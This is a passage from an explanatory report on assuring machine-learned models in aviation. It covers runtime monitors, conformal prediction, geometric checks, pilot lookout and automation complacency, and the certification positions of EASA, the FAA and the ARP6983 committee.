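Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties from 2017 on their exact copies of the tables, and four of the properties failed on at least one table. They conclude that it is unclear whether the table or the properties should define correct behaviour. This is a good question, but the four failures are weaker evidence of a conflict between the tables and the properties than they appear. Katz and colleagues checked two of the four properties on only one network each, so those properties can fail on the table for a different previous piece of advice without contradicting the proof. The other two concern scores, which Boniol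 and colleagues' diagrams do not contain, so they must have tested modified versions of these properties. Property 8, which the network violated, holds on the table, so in that case the network was clearly at fault.

A correct table can still give dangerous advice if the aircraft's sensor data is wrong. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS followed its rule but acted on a false angle-of-attack reading. Christensen and colleagues assume that every intruder broadcasts its position by ADS-B. If an intruder's transmitter fails and nothing else detects it, the system will not consult the table for that intruder, so even a perfect table cannot prevent a collision.

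## Can monitors, second sensors or pilots catch the error in flight?

Monitors, second sensors and pilots can catch many of a model's errors, but they are least likely to catch an error whose cause also affects them.

Suppose a detector misses one encounter in 1,000 and a separate check catches 99% of its misses. If the two fail independently, only one encounter in 100,000 gets past both. Now suppose that 10% of the misses happen in a condition that also defeats the check, such as fog. Those misses alone come to one encounter in 10,000, and improving the check in other conditions does not reduce them:

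| Share of the other misses that the check catches | Missed by both, no shared cause | Missed by both, 10% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,300 |
| 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 9,200 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 100% | None | 1 in 10,000 |

A check's value therefore depends on the share of the detector's misses it catches, and its overall accuracy is a poor guide to that. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 99% of them, testers need about 300 misses, and the check must catch every one. If the detector misses once per 1,000 encounters, collecting that many takes about 300,000 encounters. Testers would need the same number to show directly that the detector and the check fail together less than once in 100,000 encounters. They can collect misses faster by searching for them in simulation, but they will get only the kinds that the search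 finds.

Aviation already uses layers of protection against mid-air collisions. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes the pilots' lookout as one layer and automatic systems such as ACAS X as another.

### Monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor is a separate check that watches a model's inputs or outputs in flight and can reject them. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tried three kinds on a small runway detector. The first compares the aircraft's position and orientation with the range of approaches in the operating domain. The second measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are), and rejects the image if any is extreme compared with the training set. The third checks the values just before the network's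 output and rejects a detection if they fall outside the ranges seen for correct detections in training.

The test set had 2,212 simulated images of 79 new runways. The detector was wrong on about 20% of them, by a strict count in which a box that fitted the runway too loosely was also an error. All figures in the table are shares of the whole test set:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors remaining | Correct outputs rejected |
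|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Position and orientation | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Values inside the network | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together the monitors catch about half of the errors, and Dario and colleagues stress that they complement one another. But they reject 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would catch 41% of the errors. The detector is still wrong on 18% of the images they accept. The monitor inside the network is the most selective, catching a fifth of the errors while rejecting about a tenth of the images. The other two do barely better than chance here, but they flag unusual conditions whether or not the detector can handle them.

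Dario and colleagues also tested the image-property monitor on artificially degraded images. In the densest fog, the detector was still right on 71% of the images. The monitor caught nearly every error, but only by rejecting 95% of the images. The researchers consider a high rejection rate acceptable because such conditions are rare, but how rare they are depends on the airport. A medium level of one kind of blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, to 39%, yet the monitor rejected only 19% of the images, about as many as without the blur, and caught fewer than one error in six. The blur evidently changed the four properties little.

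### Wrong on a familiar-looking image

All these monitors need some sign that the situation or the network's response is unusual, and a white lorry on a snowy runway may give none. The image looks like one of an empty, snowy runway, so an input monitor accepts it. The detector's score is close to zero, so a check for doubtful scores also accepts the image. The monitor inside the network examines the values behind each box that the detector reports, so it has little to examine when the detector reports nothing.

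Setting a stricter limit on how unfamiliar an image can be would not help much. Dario and colleagues point out that a model can fail on inputs that resemble its training data and succeed on others that do not. A stricter monitor would reject more of the unfamiliar images that the detector handles well and still accept the image of the lorry.

### Uncertainty estimates and conformal prediction

A model can also learn to estimate its own uncertainty. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the position of each runway corner and a standard deviation for its error. The loss function penalises errors that are large compared with the predicted standard deviation, as well as needlessly large standard deviations. The typical standard deviation was about one pixel and matched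 the real errors well, though the researchers suggest increasing it by about 20% for safety-critical use. They warn that on images unlike its training data, the network may predict a very small standard deviation for a badly wrong position.

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a statistical guarantee without assuming that they follow a particular distribution. Developers run the finished model on a calibration set, which consists of new examples with known answers, and rank the errors by size. With 999 examples and an accepted failure rate of 1%, they take the 990th smallest error as the limit. The error on the next example has at least a 99% probability of staying within that limit. This holds only if the next example is exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that all 1,000 were equally likely to come in any order. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025)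 uses the method to decide when to issue a warning, at a miss rate the user chooses.

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to the boxes that two detectors draw around runways. A later step looks for the runway's corners inside the box, so the box has to contain the whole runway. The original boxes overlapped the runways well but rarely contained them completely. After Zouzou and colleagues enlarged the boxes by 11% to 16% on average, 74% to 77% of them contained the whole runway, against a target of 70%.

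The guarantee applies only to runways the detector finds, because a missed runway has no box to enlarge. It is also an average, so the boxes that are still too small could all come from night approaches. A target of 70% is far too low for a landing system, and a higher one would need larger boxes, which make the corners harder to locate precisely.

Developers could apply the same method to missed detections by using the calibration scores to set the detector's threshold. To miss at most one sign in 5,000, they would need at least 4,999 signs and would have to set the threshold at the lowest score among them. If one faded sign had a score near zero, the threshold would be near zero too, and the detector would report signs almost everywhere. A miss rate of 10⁻⁹ would require about a billion examples. Even then, the guarantee would hold only on average over the calibration sets that developers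 might have drawn, so it is weaker than the 95% confidence bound, which requires 15,000 signs without a miss for a rate of one in 5,000.

### Checks against geometry and maps

A satellite navigation receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can check whether all the measured distances fit a single position. Valentin and colleagues adapted this check to runways. The four corners give eight image coordinates, but the aircraft's position and orientation involve only six unknowns, so there is some information to spare. The software finds the position and orientation that best fit the predicted corners and calculates where the corners should then appear in the image. In simplified form, it computes

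T = Σ (predicted coordinate − expected coordinate)² ÷ σ²

where σ is the network's stated uncertainty for that coordinate. If T is larger than errors of the stated size would plausibly produce, the software rejects the whole result.

In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position fits both that error and the runway's known shape, so T exceeded the limit. Valentin and colleagues then applied the same error to all their validation images, and T clearly separated the altered results from the normal ones.

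This check can miss errors that are consistent with one another. If a knock tilts the camera, all four corners move as they would if the aircraft had turned, so the result is consistent but wrong. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check weakens as the corners' errors become more correlated, and fails if they are perfectly correlated. They tested it only on images cropped to contain the runway, so the results do not cover cases where an earlier detector missed the runway.

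A map can help catch such a miss. If satellite navigation places the aircraft two kilometres from a runway in clear weather and the detector reports no runway, the software can warn the crew of the mismatch. The same comparison works for taxiway signs whose positions the airport has surveyed. But a map doesn't show where a lorry has stopped or another aircraft is flying. The check is also unavailable when the crew is using the camera because satellite navigation has failed.

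### A second sensor or a different model

Traditional safety monitors often check a system's output against an independent source of the same information. Dario and colleagues note that this is hard for complex vision tasks, which have no straightforward alternative to neural networks. The second source may then be another network with similar weaknesses.

Zouzou and colleagues compared two detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, image by image and found no clear correlation in how well their boxes overlapped the runway. This is weak evidence that the two fail independently. Both learned from the same images, and because their average scores were near perfect, the comparison probably reflects small differences between good boxes more than shared misses. To measure shared misses, testers would have to count how often both detectors miss the same runway.

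Sensors of different kinds are more likely to fail for different reasons. Radar does not depend on colour or daylight, so it could pick up a white lorry on snow, and a transponder signal is just as clear from an aircraft below the horizon as from one above it. But two sensors can share a power supply or the software that interprets their data. Uber's test car carried radar, lidar and cameras, but they did not help when the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions.

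Designers also have to decide what the system does when two detectors disagree. If either one can raise the alarm, the system misses only the hazards that both miss, but it passes on the false alarms of both. If both must agree, the system raises fewer false alarms but misses more hazards. With two detectors that each miss one hazard in 1,000, it could then miss as many as one in 500.

### Handing over to a simpler system

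When a check rejects the model's output, something else has to replace it. One option is a simple conventional system that engineers can verify thoroughly. The store of corrections for a collision avoidance network similarly replaces the network's answer wherever developers know it is wrong. In a landing system, the replacement might be ordinary radio guidance or an automatic climb, and in a taxiing aircraft it might be the brakes.

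The handover to the trusted system has to come while a safe action is still possible. In Pai's example, an aircraft taxiing at 30 knots needs about 20 metres to brake, so a rejection 15 metres before a closed area comes too late. If the detector and its monitor both wrongly indicate that the sky is empty, nothing triggers the handover.

Handing control to the crew also carries risks. Air France flight 447 stalled and crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its automatic flight system detected faulty airspeed readings and handed control to the pilots. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* cites the accident as an example of skills lost through automation, because the investigators listed a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude among the contributing causes.

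A monitor that rejects too many good approaches can become useless. Suppose a detector misses the runway on one approach in 1,000, and its monitor catches every miss but also rejects 1% of good approaches. If crews climb away after every rejection, an airline with 1,000 approaches a day would have about one necessary climb and ten needless ones daily. Each needless climb burns fuel and adds traffic around the airport, and crews might well begin to ignore the monitor. Valentin and colleagues warn that excessive alerts could make their system unusable in practice, and Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like theirs still reject too much for safety-critical use.

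### How well pilots see other aircraft

If the detector and its monitors fail, the pilot may still see the hazard. ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024) measured how well pilots do this without help. ASSURE is a research alliance funded by the FAA. Its researchers had student pilots in Mississippi wear eye-tracking glasses and call out the aircraft they saw, without telling them the real purpose of the flights. A second aircraft then passed about 500 feet below them:

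| Encounter | Aircraft seen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking an aeroplane | 55 of 60 | 92% |
| Crossing a helicopter's path | 12 of 22 | 55% |
| Overtaking a helicopter | 15 of 33 | 45% |
| Meeting a helicopter head-on | 6 of 24 | 25% |

The pilots who saw the helicopter head-on first saw it at an average distance of about 830 metres, which leaves about eight seconds before a collision at a closing speed of 200 knots. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that their camera system should track a small helicopter with 95% probability at about 700 metres, although it does much worse when the helicopter appears against the ground. If pilots caught only a quarter of the aircraft that a detector missed, a miss rate of one in 1,000 would fall to about one in 1,300. They might catch even fewer, since a small aircraft against a cluttered background is hard for both cameras and pilots to see.

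The students were not typical of airline crews, and ASSURE found that more experienced pilots scanned more widely. But even crews who know where to look often miss the other aircraft. *Comparison of Alerted and Visually Acquired Airborne Aircraft* (1998) reports that, in about 40 hours of flight, pilots saw 39% of the aircraft that controllers or the collision warning system pointed out. When more than one source pointed out the same aircraft, they saw 58%.

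### Rare targets and reliable machines

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed in the laboratory that people miss things more often when the things are rare (*Rare targets are often missed in visual search*). When they reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

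Many later experiments have found the same effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more inclined to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not consistently change. Professional searchers were not significantly less prone to this shift than novices. The results showed signs of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller than the published average.

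The effect also appears in real work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 cancer cases to a hospital's normal breast screening over nine months. The specialists missed a much higher share of them than when they read the same cases in a session where half the images showed cancer. Targets can be even harder to find when they are rarer. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

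Boredom may explain much of this. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter and regularly asked them whether their thoughts had drifted. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of target rarity on misses.

The strength of the effect in a cockpit is uncertain. Laboratory subjects judge hundreds of unrelated images, while a pilot watches one continuous scene, knows where traffic is likely to appear and may hear about it on the radio. Caruso and colleagues found a stronger effect when people learned after every image whether they had been right, and in one experiment they describe, on spotting road hazards, the effect appeared only with such feedback. Pilots rarely get this feedback. On the other hand, a detector's misses should be far rarer than the 2% to 5% typical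 of these experiments, and few experiments have tested rates below 1%.

A second pilot may not solve the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven earlier attempts to reduce misses of rare targets, including having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports some success with occasional test targets, but mainly for the kinds of target used in the tests. An airline could similarly train crews in a simulator whose detector sometimes misses a vehicle, though this might not prepare them for a missed aircraft.

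People check less well when they rely on a machine. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* reviews evidence that automation changes where people look, reduces how often they cross-check, and sometimes leads them to prefer its wrong advice to human expertise. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that investigators have found this kind of complacency among pilots in several major incidents. The problem may be worst with very reliable systems. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, people who work with systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error.

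A more reliable detector can make pilots less likely to catch its misses, because they come to trust it. Suppose a detector misses one hazard in 100 and pilots catch 90% of those misses, so that one hazard in 1,000 gets past both. If a new detector misses one in 1,000 but pilots catch only half of its misses, one in 2,000 gets past both. The combined miss rate has only halved, although the detector's own miss rate fell tenfold. An assessor who still assumed that pilots catch 90% of misses would expect one in 10,000.

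### When crews have time and context

Errors are easier to catch in many advisory uses than on a collision course, because the person has time to check and has information that the model lacks. A pilot can compare a suggested radio frequency with the chart, and will often notice a wrong one when the expected controller does not answer. A mechanic who doubts a damage report can take another X-ray. EASA places such assistance at Level 1, the lowest of its three levels of AI.

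Participants at the Flight Safety Foundation's 2026 forum on safety management wanted AI systems to refer doubtful cases to a person. They also suggested running a new tool alongside the existing process, so that staff could compare the two before relying on the tool.

Time and context help most when the model proposes something a person can check, but a missed detection leaves the person nothing to check. A mechanic who looks only at the X-rays a model has flagged won't see a crack in an unflagged image, however much time there is. The mechanic could also examine a random 5% of the unflagged images. That would find at most about one missed crack in 20, but it would give the airline a running estimate of how often the model misses one.

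## What evidence do aviation authorities accept?

As of late 2026, the European and US aviation authorities (EASA and the FAA) have no final rules specific to learned models and judge them case by case. EASA will consider only models at development assurance level C or below, whose failure would usually be classed as "major" at worst. The FAA wants to start with even less critical functions.

EASA's main guidance is still its 2024 concept paper, which it describes as a first set of objectives rather than definitive guidance. EASA warns that following the paper does not guarantee approval. It can apply the objectives to a particular project through a certification review item, a document that records the open questions about a new design and how the developer will answer them.

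### What EASA asks developers to show

Testers of critical software usually measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests run. Every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test image can give 100% coverage. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) gives this as one reason why the usual evidence is not enough. The paper, written by engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, also describes what EASA wants.

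Developers first have to set requirements for their data, such as completeness, accuracy and correct labels, and then check that the data meet them. They also have to document how they produced each version of the model, from data collection to the last training run. If a detector misses faded signs, for example, engineers should be able to look up how many faded signs were in its training data.

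Developers then choose performance metrics and measure the model on independent data that reflect real operations. In its paper for the September 2026 conference, EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the tests cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the results relate to the safety assessment.

Objective LM-04 calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers would typically combine extensive tests on varied and difficult data with theoretical analysis. In the MLEAP project, theoretical analysis was inconclusive for deep networks, so the tests will probably have to supply most of the evidence. Developers also have to show that their models are robust to small disturbances, such as sensor noise, and to adverse conditions.

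Another objective covers moving the model from the laboratory to the aircraft. Developers train a model on powerful computers and then convert it to run on much smaller ones, and the conversion can change its scores slightly. A sign that scored just above the threshold in the laboratory might then score just below it in flight. Developers must show that the conversion does not make the model worse. If the hardware later changes, they must work out which evidence to produce again.

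EASA also wants systems to record data in service, for monitoring, for the developer's continuing safety assessment and for accident investigations. These recordings are particularly useful for missed detections, because a crew that never learns of a miss cannot report it. To find a miss in the recordings, someone has to compare the detector's output with another source, such as a surveyed map of the airport's signs.

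The amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how far people rely on the output. EASA gives the example of AI tools that approved aviation organisations use. A tool needs formal qualification if people rely on its output unchecked in safety-related work, but may not need it if they independently check all the output.

### Why levels A and B remain closed

EASA does not accept learned models at levels A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute this to limited experience in service and a lack of accepted assurance techniques. EASA also accepts only models trained by supervised learning, with training completed before they enter service. It intends to revisit these limits as techniques improve.

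The number of test flights required is a good argument for the cap. Showing that the No Entry sign detector meets the limit for hazardous failures would take about 75 million flights without a lost sign, more than any developer can fly. Mathematical proof cannot yet replace those flights for a camera-based detector.

EASA does not lower a model's level just because the model is a small part of a larger system. Otherwise, a developer could put a learned detector inside a critical landing system and treat it as a minor component. The detector must meet all the requirements of its assigned level.

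### Europe's proposed rules

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It wrote them in response to the EU's AI Act, a general law that sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. EASA expects the proposal to maintain the current level of safety while allowing AI to be used in more areas of aviation.

EASA's *MAB Minutes of the Meeting* (2025) report that the agency dropped its plan for a separate part of aviation law, called "Part AI", in favour of "detailed specifications", a form of soft law that it considers more flexible. At the meeting, held with member states in November 2025, Cyprus suggested that AI was changing so fast that the rules might be out of date by 2027. EASA replied that it was trying to speed up the process and was issuing special conditions, which are requirements for particular projects, in the meantime.

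The public could comment on the proposal until March 2026. As of September, EASA had not yet published its responses, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. A second proposal is meant to apply them to individual areas of aviation. *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, by Avionics and Testing Innovations, reported that EASA planned to publish the second proposal in 2026, but it had not appeared by September.

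The AI Act's aviation article covers airworthiness, drones and air traffic management. At the November meeting, EASA said it was working with the European Commission to add other areas, such as continuing airworthiness, which includes maintenance. A model that detects cracks in X-ray images could therefore come under the aviation framework later than a runway detector.

The new version of the concept paper, Proposed Issue 3, is further from becoming law. EASA took comments on it until 12 August 2026. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge. It also covers flights with no person present, where there would be one less chance to catch a missed detection.

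### The FAA and the cruise-level adviser

The FAA started with individual projects. It held technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023 and published an AI safety roadmap in 2024. The roadmap separates "learned" models, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" models, which keep changing, and limits the first approvals to learned models. It contains principles but no detailed certification rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the FAA's approach as applications first and EASA's as standards first.

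When a developer proposes something that existing rules do not cover, the FAA uses an issue paper to record the problem and the agreed way to show compliance. Collins Aerospace went through this process with its Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests the best cruising altitude for an airliner. The function uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs far more computing power, and the pilot decides whether to follow its suggestion.

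Collins chose this function because an error would do little harm. A bad suggestion might waste fuel, but the pilot can reject it, and the function is at level D, the lowest level with a safety effect. This let Collins and the FAA work out what evidence to require for a neural network without putting a flight at much risk.

Collins began with a white paper that described the network's design and intended use, including the operating domain. It explained how Collins had collected and prepared the data and trained the network, including its choice of tools and settings. It also gave test results to show that the network met its accuracy and reliability requirements and the criteria for an advisory function.

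The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing airworthiness requirements, and the FAA approved an issue paper to that effect. The agreement applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment. The network still had to meet the usual requirements, even though it was only one part of the software.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, conclude that developers can certify learned models under existing processes if they supply enough data and analysis. The case supports this for a simple advisory network, but it is a weak precedent for detectors. The network replaces an algorithm, so Collins could presumably calculate the right answer for any number of test cases, whereas nobody can calculate whether a photograph contains a lorry. The pilot can also question a poor altitude recommendation, but has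 nothing to question when a detector misses a lorry.

In its meetings with industry, the FAA has also listed six characteristics that it expects developers to turn into requirements for each system:

| Characteristic | What the developer has to establish |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output agrees with the expected output in the data |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its operating domain ("intended") and outside it ("unintended") |
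| Expected error | How large the error will be in use, as a statistical estimate |
| Level of confidence | How good the calculated output is, as a statistical figure |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid input values |

These suit the cruise-level adviser better than a camera, because nobody can cover every valid image. The definition of behaviour also fits detectors poorly. If a detector misses a sign in ordinary weather, the miss counts as "intended behaviour" because it happened inside the operating domain. It would have to be counted under expected error, where an average could hide a cluster of misses.

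### A joint standard that is late

For ordinary software, both authorities accept the same standard, known as DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been working since 2019 on a counterpart for learned models, called ARP6983 or ED-324. Its members include manufacturers, universities and the authorities.

The first edition of the standard will cover only supervised learning, with no learning in service and nothing above level C. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, explains that these limits guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. Developers still begin with the usual analysis of what a failure could do, and if the result is level A or B, they cannot use the standard. A second edition is to cover more techniques, including reinforcement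 learning.

The committee treats a deployed model as ordinary software that is either correct and qualified or neither. Yet the same slides equate safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of some error. The two positions are compatible if "correct" means that the model meets a requirement that allows some error rate. A detector that misses one sign in 10,000 is then correct if the requirement allows one in 5,000. But a correct detector is safe only if someone has properly derived the allowed rate from the safety target.

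The first ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. There was no sign of publication by early December. Supporting information and worked examples should follow in June 2027, so developers may have the standard for some months before they have the examples.

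The authorities may not adopt the standard even after it is published. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA is mainly worried that it will come too late to support the agency's new rules. The FAA objects that the draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model. The objection seems fair for rare errors, because a team can follow every step of a careful process and still produce a detector that misses white lorries on snow.

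### Has any authority approved a learned detector?

The leading candidate is PilotEye, a camera system from the Swiss company Daedalean that detects other aircraft. It could warn a pilot about a glider that carries no transponder. The trade publication AIN (2025) reported in June 2025 that Daedalean was seeking level C approval for PilotEye and a helicopter version from both the FAA and EASA, and expected it by the end of the year.

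By then, Daedalean had passed two of four audits. *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the US pilots' association AOPA, put the start of the third in summer 2025 and noted that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation. In ordinary software projects, the third audit covers verification, so that is when the auditors would examine evidence about missed detections. AOPA also reports that the system tolerates some dirt, fog and rain but performs worse as visibility falls, so Daedalean was working on adding infrared cameras.

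There is no public report that either authority has since approved PilotEye. This may be partly because of changes at the company. The drone maker Destinus agreed to buy Daedalean in August 2025 and, according to AIN (2025), planned to prioritise uncrewed aircraft. Daedalean's chief executive moved to a post overseeing military programmes, according to ASDNews (2025). After completing the purchase, Destinus (2026) said that work on civil aviation would continue.

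In July 2026, EASA approved a runway overrun alert for Embraer's E2 airliners, but it is not clear that the alert uses a learned model. Donald (2026), in *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA*, reports that the system calculates landing performance in real time with "predictive algorithms", which ordinary code can also do, and does not mention machine learning. The approval could easily be mistaken for the first of a learned model because Dubois, in the earlier, undated article *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected that EASA's first AI approvals might be for runway overrun alerts, followed by traffic detection.

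### Does the cap keep a single miss survivable?

The cap limits models to low-criticality functions, where something else should prevent an accident if the model makes a rare error. This lets developers and authorities learn from real misses before they trust a model with more critical functions. The FAA's roadmap likewise recommends that developers start with narrow functions, such as level D advisers, and try new systems on experimental aircraft, drones or cargo flights. SAE International and EUROCAE also describe their approach as incremental and cautious.

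However, experience at level C will come slowly, because a small fleet will probably have no hazardous events even if its detector falls well short of the target. Authorities could learn more from missed detections, which are much more frequent than accidents, if the aircraft record enough data to find them.

The cap also depends on grading the failure correctly. A missed aircraft can lead to a mid-air collision, which is catastrophic, but PilotEye is at level C because it adds to existing protection. That grade is based on the assumption that pilots, controllers or transponders will usually prevent the collision. Boeing made a similar assumption when it graded MCAS "major", and by that grade alone, a learned version of MCAS would have been within the cap.

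Authorities should therefore examine the assumption about the crew as closely as the model. EASA recognises that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether the human's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. For a traffic detector, evidence could come from simulator trials in which the detector misses an aircraft and the crew is not warned in advance.

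### Too vague or too slow?

One criticism of the guidance is that it leaves out the hardest step, connecting a model's error statistics with the safety analysis. EASA concedes that this step needs more work. In Pai's example, the permitted miss rate per image varied about a thousandfold depending on how misses were assumed to cluster, so two developers could meet the same objectives with very different requirements. For missed detections, it would help if the authorities required a loss rate per encounter, with a confidence bound and separate results for the worst conditions.

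Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, rejects "black box" systems whose inputs, processing and decisions people cannot understand or track. The association also says that calling a system AI does not justify controlling it less. Taken literally, the demand that people be able to understand and track these systems could exclude most image detectors. Better explanations of a detector's decisions would help engineers find the cause of a known miss, but would not show how often the detector misses something.

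Manufacturers have the opposite complaint. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if the FAA and EASA demand different evidence, developers will have to certify each system twice, which could delay AI that improves safety or make it too expensive to build. Their own employers would benefit from a single process, but the delay would harm others too.

Suppose pilots on their own miss half of the aircraft on a collision course, and a detector misses one in ten. If the two fail independently, both would miss only one aircraft in 20. Even if pilots stopped looking out and relied on the detector, they would miss one in ten, compared with the half they miss while the detector awaits approval.

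Some flights can become more dangerous even when the average improves. If one encounter in ten is with an aircraft seen against the ground, the detector might miss 90% of those and only about 1% of the others. Pilots who had stopped looking out would then miss 90% of the aircraft against the ground, compared with 50% before they had the detector. An authority could reasonably approve such a system for the lives it saves overall, but it would need the miss rate for each kind of encounter to warn crews where to keep looking.

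The argument about delay is strongest for warning systems that add to a pilot's own lookout, but the cap already allows those. PilotEye is within the cap and still has no reported approval, so raising the cap would not help, though a common standard and mutual acceptance of evidence might. The cap does hold back systems that would steer away from a collision without waiting for a pilot, which could save people when a warning would come too late. These systems could also turn a false alarm into a dangerous manoeuvre, so their developers would need to bound both missed detections and false alarms.
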